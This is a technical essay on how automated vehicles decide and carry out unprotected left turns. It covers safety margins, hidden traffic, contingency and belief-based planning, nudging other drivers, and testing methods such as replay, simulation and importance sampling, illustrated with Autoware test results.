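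But a failure rate of 5% or 10% is much too high for a left turn, even though most failures mean less room than promised, not a crash. Lower rates require more data. To give a finite correction, the method needs at least 999 recorded cases for a failure rate of one in 1,000, and at least 999,999 for one in a million. The test also covered all kinds of driving, and its 4 s horizon would end before the turn in the worked example is complete.

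Exchangeability also fails easily. With one predicted future and a 10% failure rate, the correction was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore, so a vehicle using the Pittsburgh correction in Singapore would have far too small a margin. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that the guarantees fail when conditions change in this way. It proposes measuring something that explains the change, such as traffic density, and generating artificial recordings to match.

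A vehicle's own driving can also cause this shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a circular problem in which an engineer uses recorded behaviour to change how the vehicle drives, and people then react differently to it. If a smaller correction lets the vehicle turn into shorter gaps, more through drivers will have to brake, and the old recordings contain few such encounters. The paper's method estimates how much each change in driving could alter people's behaviour and enlarges the correction accordingly. Chang and Ahmed avoid the problem by claiming no guarantee for a vehicle that keeps replanning as it drives.

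### Worst cases or probabilities

Supporters of worst-case margins doubt that anyone can verify a very small probability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and argue that society will expect automated vehicles to be 1,000 times safer. Demonstrating that by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. Even then the evidence would be weak, because an event that happens once in N hours on average has roughly a 37% chance of not happening in N hours. Any change to the planning software would require repeating the driving. Simulation does not solve the problem, because a simulator that reproduces how people react to one version of the software may be wrong about the next version.

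IEEE's working group adds that engineers can formally verify a model built on explicit assumptions. After a crash, investigators can check whether the through driver exceeded the assumed acceleration limit. They would learn much less from a neural network's estimate that the risk was 0.0001%.

The main objection to worst-case margins is that they can stop a vehicle from moving at all. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) gives the example of overtaking a slow car in the next lane. The slow car could change lanes at any moment, so within a few seconds its reachable set covers both lanes, and the automated vehicle has to stay behind it. A human driver knows that the slow car cannot block both lanes at once.

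Da keeps the worst-case guarantee but applies it to a set of responses instead of a single plan. A vehicle that replans ten times a second carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan, so the plan need not be safe against everything that might happen later. The vehicle only needs a safe response to each possible future. Two responses may differ only after the futures have diverged and the sensors have had time to detect it. In Da's simulations, which included unprotected left turns, a planner built on this principle was safer and better at negotiating with other drivers.

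This helps a turning vehicle most at the start of the turn. While the vehicle can still stop, it may begin to turn without being sure that the through driver will hold speed, because it can abandon the turn if the through car accelerates. After the commit point, it may only be able to hurry, so the argument for the full worst-case margin applies again. Da also concedes that a vehicle whose sensors fail after it has made a plan can no longer react, so it needs a path that is safe against everything it knew about.

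The other reply is that worst-case margins also rest on assumptions about probability, which are left unstated. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are a compromise, because normal traffic would be impossible if drivers assumed that the car ahead could brake infinitely hard. Anyone who sets the acceleration limit at 2 m/s² assumes that drivers exceed it rarely enough to ignore, without stating how rarely. In the worked example, changing only the response time varies the RSS gap between 3.5 s and 7.7 s, a larger difference than that between RSS and the other methods.

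That reply seems right, and it suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Engineers cannot directly measure a crash rate of one in a billion hours, but they can measure how hard thousands of through drivers accelerate when someone turns in front of them. They could set the acceleration limit so that, say, one driver in 10,000 exceeds it, and publish that figure with the limit. This would keep the worst-case method's clarity and make its implicit probability explicit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would object that ordinary behaviour may be a poor guide to the rare cases that end in crashes. They have a point about inattentive drivers, because recordings of attentive drivers are little help in predicting how long someone looking at a phone will take to respond.

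### How much risk justifies a turn

None of these methods determines how small ε or η should be. A simple cost comparison can. If p is the probability that turning now leads to a crash, the expected cost of turning is p times the cost of a crash. The vehicle should therefore turn only if

p < cost of waiting / cost of a crash

Suppose, for illustration, that time is worth $20 an hour and a crash costs $100,000 on average. Waiting another 10 s costs about 5.6 cents, so the vehicle should turn now only if the crash risk is below one in 1.8 million. The rule treats the later turn as free of risk. If that turn also carries risk, p should be the difference in risk between turning now and turning later.

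The same comparison shows whether a larger margin is worthwhile. With 1,200 oncoming cars an hour, requiring a gap of 7.3 s instead of 5.4 s adds 14 s to the mean wait, which costs about 8 cents. The longer gap is worthwhile if it prevents at least one crash in every 1.3 million turns. If five more cars are waiting behind, the cost is six times as high, and the longer gap has to prevent at least one crash in about 210,000 turns. With 600 oncoming cars an hour and nobody behind, preventing one crash in 5 million turns is enough.

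On these figures, a large margin is easy to justify on a quiet road but more debatable at a busy junction with a queue. It prevents fewer crashes than there are drivers who speed up, because many of those drivers would brake once they noticed the turning vehicle.

A vehicle can't apply the rule directly from moment to moment, because no predictor is known to be calibrated for probabilities as low as one in a million. The rule is more useful to the people who set the margin in advance. It also doesn't consider who benefits and who is put at risk. The turning vehicle's passengers save time, while the through driver shares the risk without having agreed to it.

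### Lanes the vehicle cannot see

These margins apply only if the vehicle has detected the oncoming car. When a queue hides part of the through lane, a careful planner assumes that a car is approaching fast from just beyond the visible stretch.

Once the vehicle assumes a maximum speed for a hidden car, the calculation is the same as for a visible one. If hidden cars may travel at up to 20 m/s and the vehicle wants 1 s to spare, it must see 107 m of empty lane before it turns. If it can see only 60 m, a hidden car could arrive in 3 s, well before the turn is complete. Without an assumed maximum speed, no view would be long enough. RSS therefore lets a vehicle rule out unreasonable speeds, but otherwise requires it to treat every hidden position as possibly occupied and does not excuse it for failing to see a car.

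The vehicle can rule out some imaginary cars by remembering what it has seen. Suppose it sees 130 m of empty lane and then a truck blocks the view. One second later, a car travelling at 20 m/s or less could be no closer than 110 m, so the turn is still possible. After two seconds, the car could be as close as 90 m, and the vehicle has to wait.

In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) built a planner that looks ahead in this way. It chooses the plan that works best if no hidden car appears, but only among plans that leave a safe way out if one does. They simulated a vehicle approaching a hill crest at about 50 km/h, where the visible distance fell from 50 m to 15 m.

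| Planner | Road clear beyond the crest | Stationary car beyond the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden cars | Keeps its speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Checks each plan for hidden cars and brakes if it fails | Brakes hard, then speeds up again | Stops just in time |
| Allows for hidden cars while planning | Slows down early and smoothly | Stops in time |

A vehicle approaching a left turn with a blocked view faces a similar choice between slowing early and braking suddenly, although Nyberg and colleagues did not simulate this case. Their guarantee holds if the vehicle starts from a safe state, the reachable sets are large enough and the sensors detect everything in view. It covers only hidden drivers who obey traffic rules, so it does not cover a driver who speeds through a red light.

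An automated vehicle going straight faces the same danger. Nyberg and colleagues cite an April 2024 collision in Phoenix in which an SUV stopped in the next lane hid a left-turning car from a Waymo vehicle until the car crossed the Waymo's path. To be safe from every hidden car, an automated vehicle would have to slow down whenever it passed a stopped vehicle near a junction.

A probabilistic planner can estimate how likely a hidden stretch of road is to be occupied instead of assuming that it is. The Robot Report describes a system from the Toyota Research Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that divides the road into short segments and estimates whether each contains a car. Segments that the vehicle has never seen add to the risk, so it edges forward for a better view until the total risk is low enough. The system also estimates whether an approaching driver has noticed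 the vehicle based on how long the driver has been able to see it. The researchers found that lingering in the junction raised the risk again.

In more than 100 trials, remote-controlled model cars that estimated hidden traffic turned left at a busy, obstructed junction. They avoided collisions 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the conditions, while cars using other methods sometimes collided in every run. The trials show that estimating hidden traffic helps, but a system that may crash in 30% of turns under the worst conditions is far from safe enough for the road.

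### What rules and standards require

Traffic rules require the turning driver to give way but seldom specify a margin, so a vehicle that leaves 0.5 s and one that leaves 5 s may both comply. Mcity notes that the rules often amount to "Yield to oncoming traffic, proceed when safe", which a human can interpret but a programmer cannot use directly.

IEEE 2846 does not specify a number for the safety margin. According to *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, it does not prescribe how an automated vehicle should behave or how to check that it conforms. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) adds that the standard covers only a minimum set of assumptions about motion and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. A company can therefore consider every assumption in the standard and still choose a small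 margin. The standard is voluntary, so it binds a company only where a law or contract adopts it.

IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (2026) announces IEEE 2846a, an amendment that extends the standard to more scenarios and more kinds of road user, and IEEE 3321, a companion guide on how to apply the standard's assumptions. Shinde and colleagues link their left-turn rule to another document, SAE J3237, whose measures include how often a vehicle violates its safety envelope, the space it should keep around itself. Counting violations requires defining the envelope first, which for an unprotected left turn means choosing τ.

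## Carrying out the turn when the driver may surprise

A safety margin determines whether a turn may begin. The oncoming driver can still speed up a second later, when the automated vehicle is already moving, so the vehicle also needs a way to change its plan.

### One prediction and one plan

The simplest design predicts what the oncoming driver will do and then plans one path based on that prediction. Suppose the predictor gives the driver a 60% chance of yielding, and the gap is too short to turn unless the driver yields. If the planner acts on the most likely outcome, it will turn, and it will be wrong four times in ten. A planner that instead avoids everything the driver might do will wait for this car, then for the next, and may never move in dense traffic. Mustafa and colleagues call this the frozen robot problem.

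Neither planner accounts for the information the vehicle will gain over the next second, and frequent replanning does not fully solve this. A planner that always follows the most likely outcome can reverse its decision whenever the estimated probability crosses 50%, which may explain some of the turns that automated vehicles start and then abandon.

### The commit point in the worked example

The vehicle in the worked example travels 15 m before its rear leaves the conflict zone. If it is 5 m long and the zone is 4 m deep, its front bumper starts 6 m short of the zone. Suppose it keeps accelerating for the 0.5 s its brakes take to respond, then slows at 6 m/s². If the oncoming driver holds 15 m/s, the turn proceeds as follows.

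| Time since the decision to go | Turning vehicle | Oncoming car's distance from the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | At rest, 6 m short of the zone | 75 m |
| 2.1 s | Commit point: 3.4 m short, moving at 3.2 m/s | 43 m |
| 2.9 s | Front enters the zone | 31 m |
| 4.4 s | Rear leaves the zone | 9 m |

For the first 2.1 s, the vehicle can continue, hold its speed or stop short of the zone. After that it can only finish the turn, and accelerating harder saves little time. Accelerating at 4 m/s² instead of 2 m/s² from the commit point, after the same half-second delay, saves about 0.3 s.

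If the turning vehicle decides to brake half a second after the commit point, it stops with its front 3.2 m inside the zone, blocking the through lane. The oncoming car is 28 m away when the braking starts. If the oncoming driver takes 1 s to react, the car has 13 m left and must decelerate at 8.5 m/s² to stop, which is about the limit on a dry road. If the turning vehicle had kept going, it would have cleared the zone 0.6 s before the oncoming car arrived. Braking can still be right if the oncoming driver has already slowed enough to stop, but it is a poor default. A Cruise vehicle braked partway through its turn before the 2022 crash in San Francisco.

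*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) requires engineers to prove that stopping as quickly as possible at a junction is safe. Its example is a right turn across oncoming traffic, the mirror image of the unprotected left turn, and it gives accelerating out of the junction as an alternative to stopping.

*Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyses a left turn in which an obstruction hides through traffic moving at 25 mph. The automated vehicle can stop short of the conflict zone if the oncoming car appears early in the turn, but there is a later stretch where the vehicle can neither stop short nor clear the zone in time. The only remedy is to avoid starting such a turn at speed.

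The vehicle also needs room to leave the intersection. A pedestrian who steps onto the exit crosswalk after the commit point can force it to stop with its rear in the conflict zone. Shinde and colleagues therefore let the vehicle enter only if the crosswalk is clear, the gap is acceptable, and the signal permits the turn.

### A shared start and several continuations

Contingency planning uses the time before the commit point to observe the driver. The planner prepares one plan for each thing the driver may do, and all the plans must begin with the same action. The vehicle carries out this shared start while watching the driver, then follows the plan that matches what the driver does. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the shared start the trunk and the parts that follow it branches.

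In the worked example, the vehicle starts rolling in the trunk of the plan, then either completes the turn in one branch or stops short of the zone in the other. To reach the zone before the vehicle has cleared it, a through driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² has to begin within 1.3 s of the vehicle's decision. The commit point comes 2.1 s after the decision, so the vehicle has at least 0.8 s to notice the acceleration and choose the stopping branch. If the driver accelerates at 3 m/s², the vehicle may have only 0.25 s.

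If the vehicle can reliably recognise the 2 m/s² acceleration within 0.5 s, it can start when the oncoming car is 73 m away, a gap of 4.9 s. Without the option of stopping, it would need 85 m, or 5.6 s. With 1,200 oncoming cars an hour, the shorter gap cuts the mean wait from about 11 s to 7 s. Neither gap includes any spare time, and the shorter one depends on good brakes as well as good sensors.

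The planner also has to decide when the branches may separate. If it assumes that the driver's intent will be clear after 1 s when it really takes 2 s, the vehicle will have to guess which branch to take. If it separates them too late, one path has to suit every possibility for longer, and the vehicle is as overcautious as before. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that wait until the predicted outcomes are statistically distinct, and others that calculate the last moment at which every branch is still safe, which at a left turn is the commit point. They suggest combining the two methods, using the safety calculation to set the deadline and the prediction to choose the best time before it.

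*CoPlanner* (2025) uses a neural network to generate the shared start and many possible continuations for all nearby vehicles together. Zheng and colleagues note that its branches separate at a fixed time and are weighted equally, however likely they are. Branching plans can also cover uncertainty about the road. In a 2019 left-turn study that Zheng and colleagues cite, the planner kept one branch for normal grip and one for a slippery surface.

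Planners of this kind can run in tens of milliseconds when there are few branches. But three oncoming cars that may each yield or continue produce eight combinations, and a second decision by each produces 64. Designers have to discard some combinations, and might discard the one that happens. The planner also has no prepared response to a driver who does something outside the listed options.

### Going straight past a driver who may turn

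Da's planner in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* applies the same idea to an automated vehicle with right of way. It plans a path for each possible future, and that path must avoid every collision in that future. Two paths may differ only once the vehicle can tell their futures apart, so if the futures look identical up to time t − δ, where δ is the sensing delay, the paths must be identical up to time t.

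The safety proof holds only if one of the listed futures actually happens. At every moment, the vehicle follows the path for a future that matches what it has seen so far. The paths for all such futures, including the real one, are identical up to that moment, so the vehicle has been following the collision-free path for the real future without knowing which one it was.

In the reverse case of the worked example, the automated vehicle is 75 m from the conflict zone at 15 m/s and a human is waiting to turn left. With a single plan that allows for the turn, the vehicle has to start braking at once, at 1.5 m/s². With a two-branch plan, it can hold its speed for up to 2.5 s and still stop before the conflict zone by braking firmly, at 3 m/s². Slowing gently first, at 1 m/s² for 2 s, would extend that limit to about 3.5 s and delay the vehicle by 0.6 s, but the waiting driver may take the slowing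 as an invitation to turn.

Da compared the branching planner with one that plans a single path around every position the other car could reach. In the left-turn test, a scripted car might turn across the automated vehicle's path. Over ten batches of 100 runs, the branching planner went through first in 57% of runs and the single-path planner in 34%, with no additional collisions. Planning two branches takes between one and two times as much computing as planning one path.

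This is good evidence that the single-path planner yielded more than it needed to, but weaker evidence of safety, because the scripted drivers had simple options. In a harder merging test, where some of the scripted movements were unrealistic or malicious, the branching planner collided in 5% of runs and the single-path planner in 16%.

### Planning with beliefs

A tree of branches prepares for information that will arrive anyway, but does not show how much that information is worth. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) puts a value on it. Its main parts are:

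- The state is everything that affects what happens next, including the driver's intent, which the vehicle cannot see.
- An observation is what the sensors report, such as the other car's position and speed.
- The belief is a probability for each possible state, which the vehicle updates with every observation.
- The reward scores each action in each state, for example by penalising collisions and delay.

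*Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Kochenderfer and Cosgun, 2017) defines the task as finding a policy that maximises the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief.

For example, suppose a conflict is as bad as 1,000 s of waiting, the next safe gap is 10 s away, and the driver has a 60% chance of yielding. Turning now has an expected cost of 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 s, so waiting for the next gap is much better. But the vehicle can also watch for one more second before deciding. Suppose 70% of yielding drivers brake hard during that second, compared with 0.5% of the others. The vehicle will see hard braking 42% of the time, and the chance of a conflict is then only 0.47%. Turning at that point costs 1 + 4.7 = 5.7 s in all. If the driver does not brake hard, the vehicle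 waits for the next gap, at the original cost of 10 s. The average is

0.42 × 5.7 + 0.58 × 10 = 8.2 s

so the chance to watch is worth 1.8 s. It has value only because it can change the decision. If hard braking still left a 2% risk, turning would cost more than 20 s and the vehicle would wait whatever it saw.

Shu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, built such a planner for left turns at junctions without signals. The hidden part of the state is whether the oncoming car will turn left, right or go straight. In simulation, the vehicle entered the junction fairly fast, then slowed and crept forward until the other car's route became clear. It then accelerated through or braked.

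The planner gains 4 million points for completing the turn and loses 4 million for a collision. Ignoring smaller terms, a vehicle that had only one chance to turn would accept almost a 50% risk of a crash. It behaves cautiously because it can usually wait and collect the reward later. Shu and colleagues describe the method as "safety guaranteed", but they support this with two simulated encounters, each with one oncoming car and perfect sensing. Their planner also assumes that oncoming cars hold their speed, so it can infer where a driver is going but not whether a driver going straight will yield.

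The main practical difficulty is computing time. At each step, Shu and colleagues' vehicle chooses one of nine accelerations and whether to begin the sharp part of the turn, which makes 18 possible actions. Over five steps, these form 1.9 million sequences, not counting the different observations the vehicle might make along the way. Planners therefore sample a small share of the possibilities. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), designed for real-time use on ordinary processors, chooses among nine actions, each lasting 2 s, and looks 8 s ahead, which gives 6,561 sequences. Actions this long are coarse for a turn whose commit point comes after 2.1 s, although frequent replanning can compensate.

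*Vec-QMDP* also relies on an older shortcut, QMDP, which assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. The vehicle then has no reason to creep forward to find out the driver's intent, because the planner assumes it will learn that intent whatever it does. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) makes a similar criticism of planners that only infer the most likely intention. The loss in performance may be modest in practice. In the motorway simulations of *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (2020), a fuller POMDP planner beat both overconfident and conservative planners, but in some cases it only matched QMDP.

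The fuller method had a clearer advantage in a small comparison at simulated four-way junctions. Tiwari, Vazhaeparampil and Preston (2025), in *Assistive Decision-Making for Right of Way Navigation at Uncontrolled Intersections*, ran four planners through 60 scenarios, about a third of them deliberately difficult. Fixed rules avoided collisions in 62% of runs, QMDP in 93%, and a planner that sampled 150 possible futures in 98% or 99% (the paper's text and table differ). The discrepancy in computing times is much larger, with the sampling planner at least 15 times slower than QMDP according to the text but almost equal to it according to the table.

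### Creeping forward

Creeping forward lets the vehicle watch for longer, often from a better viewpoint, and shortens the rest of the turn. Shu and colleagues' planner crossed the junction about 1.5 s sooner than one restricted to a single curved path, because it kept moving and waited closer to the exit. In recordings of real junctions, human drivers did much the same, starting the sharp part of their turns at a few typical points.

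If the vehicle in the worked example first creeps 4 m forward and stops, its clearing time falls from 4.4 s to 3.8 s. With the oncoming car 75 m away, even a driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² from the start would now arrive just after the zone is clear. But the vehicle now starts only 2 m from the zone, so it reaches the commit point 1.2 s after the decision to go instead of 2.1 s, which leaves 0.9 s less time to abort the turn.

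According to *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, most jurisdictions forbid drivers from entering a junction intending to stop there for a better view. In Fort Collins, however, drivers may pull forward on a green light and wait inside the junction. Because the rules vary, an automated vehicle would need the local rule in its map.

### Probing for a reaction

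A vehicle can also edge out to prompt a response from the oncoming driver, who is probably willing to yield if they slow down. The planner that Mustafa and colleagues published in August 2026, which uses a neural network to predict reactions to each plan, does this without any explicit reward for information. If the predicted reactions to a passive plan are split between yielding and continuing, the other car's possible positions cover a wide area and the estimated collision risk is high. If an assertive plan makes nearly all the simulated drivers yield, the estimated risk falls and the planner favors that plan. When the real driver does not respond, the network soon predicts that the driver will continue, the estimated risk rises and the vehicle holds back. This works only if real drivers yield as often as the network predicts.

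In the 20 simulated left turns reported earlier, the probing planner had no collisions and one deadlock, while each of the four simpler planners had one or two collisions and two to six deadlocks. It was hardly faster, averaging 2.62 m/s compared with 2.60 m/s for the planner that ignored reactions. Its advantage in completing the maneuver was clearer when merging into an adjacent lane, where it succeeded in 75% of runs and the others in 38% to 63%. Not all of these percentages are possible with the stated 20 runs, but they would fit 16.

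Twenty runs are too few to estimate the rate of rare crashes. A planner that crashed in one turn out of 100 would still have an 82% chance of completing 20 without a collision. If 20 runs produce no collisions, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a collision, and the simulated drivers would have to behave like real ones.

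### Influencing a driver who may turn

An automated vehicle going straight can similarly try to influence the driver waiting to turn by changing speed. In the nudging experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues, participants turned more often when the oncoming car braked briefly and then regained its speed, while brief acceleration had no detectable effect. The word "nudge" comes from behavioural economics, where it means a small change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding anything.

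The braking nudge may have worked simply because it gave participants more time. It put the car 4 m behind where it would otherwise have been, which added 0.22 to 0.28 s. In the experiment's regression, the nudge had the same effect on decisions as starting with an extra 0.27 s. Participants seem to have responded to about the amount of extra time they got, although many decided before the manoeuvre was over.

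The accelerating nudge shortened the gap by the same amount of time, but its estimated effect was only about a quarter as large. It is a bad way to tell a driver to wait, because the gap shrinks and the driver may not notice. Two seconds of acceleration did discourage turning, but the vehicle then arrived 8 m/s faster. If an automated vehicle is planning to go first, there is little reason for it to do anything except hold its speed.

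Zgonnikov and colleagues used their evidence accumulation model to predict how other braking nudges would affect a driver who starts with a gap of 90 m and 6 s. The model predicted that longer and harder braking would make drivers more likely to turn and slower to decide. Even when the car slowed from 15 to 2.5 m/s, the model predicted that 2% of drivers would wait, because it does not let drivers reconsider after deciding. Nobody has yet tested these predictions on people.

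Brief braking did not have this effect in the overtaking experiment by Mohammad and colleagues, even when the oncoming car braked at 5 m/s² for 2 s and ended up 20 m behind where it would have been. The car was at least 240 m away when it appeared, compared with 80 m in the left-turn experiment, so participants may not have seen it slow down.

### Who bears the risk

Probing places a burden on the through driver, who has not agreed to it. When a turning vehicle edges towards the conflict zone, the through driver has to judge whether it will stop. Some drivers will brake needlessly, perhaps with another car close behind, and some may swerve. Zheng and colleagues include among the field's open problems how to share risk between road users and how to make an automated vehicle's actions easy for others to interpret.

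A braking nudge has a similar fault. Zgonnikov and colleagues describe the nudge as a brief signal to go, followed at once by a claim to priority. It roughly doubled the odds of a negative rating from participants, while two seconds of braking multiplied those odds by about 30. The researchers do not yet recommend nudges on the road, partly because the car's own passengers might dislike them.

Defenders of probing can reply that human drivers do it constantly, and that a vehicle that never does it holds up the queue behind it, where drivers may take risks to get around it. Even when a car is stationary, the through driver may not know whether it is about to move.

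A turning vehicle is sometimes justified in edging forward to see whether the through driver will yield. This adds little physical risk if the vehicle creeps slowly, stays short of the commit point and would still stop if the through driver did nothing, though people may still misread it. A vehicle that moves into the other driver's path to force a response relies on that driver to be attentive and able to brake. Investigators most often attribute left-turn crashes to drivers not looking properly, so a planner should not assume that the other driver is paying attention when it tests whether they will yield. The same standard suggests that a through vehicle should brake when it is going to yield and otherwise keep a steady speed.

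### Routing around the turn

The vehicle can also avoid the turn by taking another route. *Making intersections safer with I2V communication* (2018) cites a report from that year that Waymo's cars had difficulty with unprotected left turns. Shinde and colleagues assign the manoeuvre a high safety load, which is another reason to avoid it.

The traditional alternative to a left turn is to drive past the junction and make three right turns. Around a block with sides of 150 m, this adds 600 m, or 72 s at an average of 30 km/h. With 1,200 oncoming cars an hour, a vehicle that requires a 7.3 s gap waits only 24 s on average. At that flow, the detour saves time only if the vehicle requires a gap of more than about 10 s. A long wait is not a reason to give up, because if cars arrive at random, the expected remaining wait is the same after each car passes.

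The detour might still be worth taking for safety. At the earlier illustrative values of $20 an hour for time and $100,000 for a crash, the extra 72 s costs 40 cents, so the detour has to prevent one crash in every 250,000 turns to break even. But it also adds risks, because the vehicle makes three right turns across crosswalks and drives straight through the original junction twice, once on each road. Each time it drives through, an oncoming human driver may turn left across its path.

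A detour works better if the vehicle plans it before reaching the junction. If the route planner adds a time penalty to every unprotected left turn, it will choose a junction with a green arrow whenever doing so adds little time to the trip. The penalty can rise with traffic, speed and blocked views, so that the vehicle still turns left on quiet streets but avoids the few junctions where its margin would be hardest to maintain.

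## Testing the turn and reading the road record

Testing an unprotected left turn requires another driver, because dealing with that driver is the hard part. The stages of testing differ mainly in who or what plays that role. Developers usually start with the cheapest and safest stage, work towards the most realistic, and return to earlier stages whenever the software changes.

| Stage | The other driver | What it is good for | Main weakness |
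|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | A recorded person who cannot react | Checking detection and prediction | Misleading once the vehicle departs from what happened |
| Simulation | A model that reacts | Huge numbers of turns, including dangerous ones | Only as good as the model |
| Test track | A robot carrying a dummy car | Real brakes, tyres and sensors | Few runs, with scripted movements |
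| Supervised driving | Real people | Real traffic, with a human ready to take over | The supervisor prevents many of the failures |
| Driverless driving | Real people | The actual crash rate | Crashes are rare, and the public shares the risk |

At every stage, the tester first has to define a pass. Shinde and colleagues distinguish a behaviour, such as turning left, from a competency, which adds the conditions and the measure of success. "Turns left in rain across traffic at up to 20 m/s, and clears the conflict zone at least 1 s before the next car arrives" is specific enough to test, while "turns left safely" is too vague. Shinde and colleagues also sort measures by how much access the tester needs. An outside tester can work out the post-encroachment time (PET) from video, but needs the vehicle's internal data to find out what it predicted the other driver would do.

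### Why replayed traffic misleads

In a replay, the automated vehicle's software drives through a recorded scene while every other vehicle repeats its recorded motion. Suppose a human turned left in front of a through car that was 75 m away and travelling at 15 m/s, and the through driver braked at 1 m/s² in response. The through car reached the conflict zone after 6.3 s.

In the replay, the automated vehicle from the worked example sets off 1 s later than the human did. The recorded car still brakes when it did in the recording, before the turn has begun, and the automated vehicle finishes with 1.0 s to spare. A real driver would probably have held 15 m/s for that extra second. If they then braked just as gently, the automated vehicle would have had only 0.4 s to spare.

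Replays can also overstate the danger of a turn. If the left-turning driver in the recording waited, the through driver had no reason to slow down. An automated vehicle that turns in the same scene may collide with the recorded car, even though a real driver would have slowed down. A developer who adjusts the software to avoid such collisions will make it more cautious than necessary.

A replay of recorded traffic is accurate until the automated vehicle does something another driver would have reacted to. Replay can therefore test whether the vehicle detects an oncoming car and whether its predictions are calibrated, since neither test requires it to move differently from the recorded vehicle. It is inadequate for testing the turn itself, because the automated vehicle may move differently and the recorded drivers cannot respond.

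### Checking a simulated driver

Simulated drivers who react solve this problem only if they react as people do. A tester can check this against recordings from junctions that the modellers did not use, by comparing the share of gaps drivers accept, how soon they brake and how much time they leave.

The tester also has to check how simulated drivers respond when the approaching car changes speed. In the nudging experiment, 67% of drivers turned in front of a car 5.5 s away, but 90% turned when that car braked for two seconds. A simulated driver who turned 67% of the time in both cases would match recordings of steady traffic perfectly but be useless for testing an automated vehicle that slows as it approaches.

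Simulated drivers can also be checked by comparing their crash rate with that of real drivers. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* describes a virtual copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test site filled with simulated human traffic. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021, and the mix of crash types closely resembled Ann Arbor's.

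Matching rare events is harder than matching average speeds, so this result deserves some weight. But the total could be right even if the simulated drivers behave unrealistically, because drivers who choose gaps too carefully and brake too slowly could still crash at the normal rate. Only one of the site's six junctions with signals has an unprotected left turn, so the total provides little evidence about that manoeuvre. The researchers also had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times to compare with the simulation.

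### Making rare failures common

At three crashes per million miles, ordinary simulation would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving. The Michigan researchers therefore make dangerous behaviour more common and correct for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If a driver's behaviour in run i has probability pᵢ in real traffic and qᵢ in the simulation, a crash in that run counts as pᵢ/qᵢ of a crash. The estimated rate over n runs is

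(1/n) × Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

where the sum includes only the runs that end in a crash.

Suppose one through driver in 10,000 accelerates hard when someone turns in front of them, and the simulation makes one in ten do so. In 1,000 runs, about 100 drivers accelerate, and perhaps 20 of those runs end in a crash. Each crash counts as (1/10,000)/(1/10), or one thousandth of a crash, so the estimate is 20 crashes per million turns. Without this weighting, it would be 20,000 per million. A simulation using the real rate of one in 10,000 would need 50,000 turns on average to produce one crash.

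The method requires much less computing but does not measure how often real drivers accelerate. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

The researchers used this method to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 laps of the virtual site. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The researchers gave the software the exact positions of all other vehicles, so poor detection could not have caused the crashes.

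The laps also exposed a fault in left turns. Although it had a green light to turn, Autoware slowed and stopped, blocking the traffic behind it, because it predicted that a car on the cross street would drive through the junction. That car was facing a red light, but the prediction software did not account for traffic lights. Standard left-turn tests with one oncoming car would have missed this fault.

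### Too cautious and unsafe at once

The same researchers tested Autoware on 14 driving tasks, and it passed six. For the unprotected left turn, they chose 91 starting situations that differed in the oncoming car's speed and distance, and ran each three times. A collision in any run meant failure.

Seven of the 273 runs resulted in a collision, and all seven began with a time to collision of 0.40 to 1.11 s. Time to collision is the gap between the vehicles divided by their closing speed. The researchers deliberately included difficult situations, so the 2.6% collision rate is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

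The researchers tried to exclude situations in which a collision was unavoidable. They calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a collision in each situation, and left out any that required braking at more than 7.06 m/s² or accelerating at more than 2.87 m/s². All seven collisions were therefore avoidable by the test's own standard.

The detailed results mostly support this. The seven collisions came from five starting situations, and Autoware avoided a collision in at least one of its three attempts at each. In the runs that ended in a collision, it braked from the start but averaged only 1.85 to 2.68 m/s². The researchers calculate that it needed 2.1 to 9.4 m/s².

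The upper figure exceeds what a dry road allows, but it appears to include 0.75 m of clearance in front of the conflict zone. Autoware normally took this turn at 3.6 m/s. In the closest of the collisions, it started 1.4 m from the zone. At that speed and distance, a vehicle can stop just short of the zone by braking at a little under 5 m/s² if the brakes respond immediately. If they took 0.2 s to respond, it would need more than 9 m/s², so braking alone would probably not have prevented the most sudden collision in a real car. The collisions that were easiest to avoid needed only slightly firmer braking.

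Of the collision-free runs, 92% were "ultra-conservative" when rated only by the shortest time to collision during the run. When the researchers rated each run by its least cautious measure, 66% of all runs were "ultra-conservative", 10% were "aggressive", and few fell in between. Whenever a collision-free run began with more than 1.64 s to a collision, Autoware let the other car pass and left a PET of at least 4.2 s. Many of the collision-free runs that began with less time were near misses, including 13 in which both vehicles were at the conflict point at the same time without touching.

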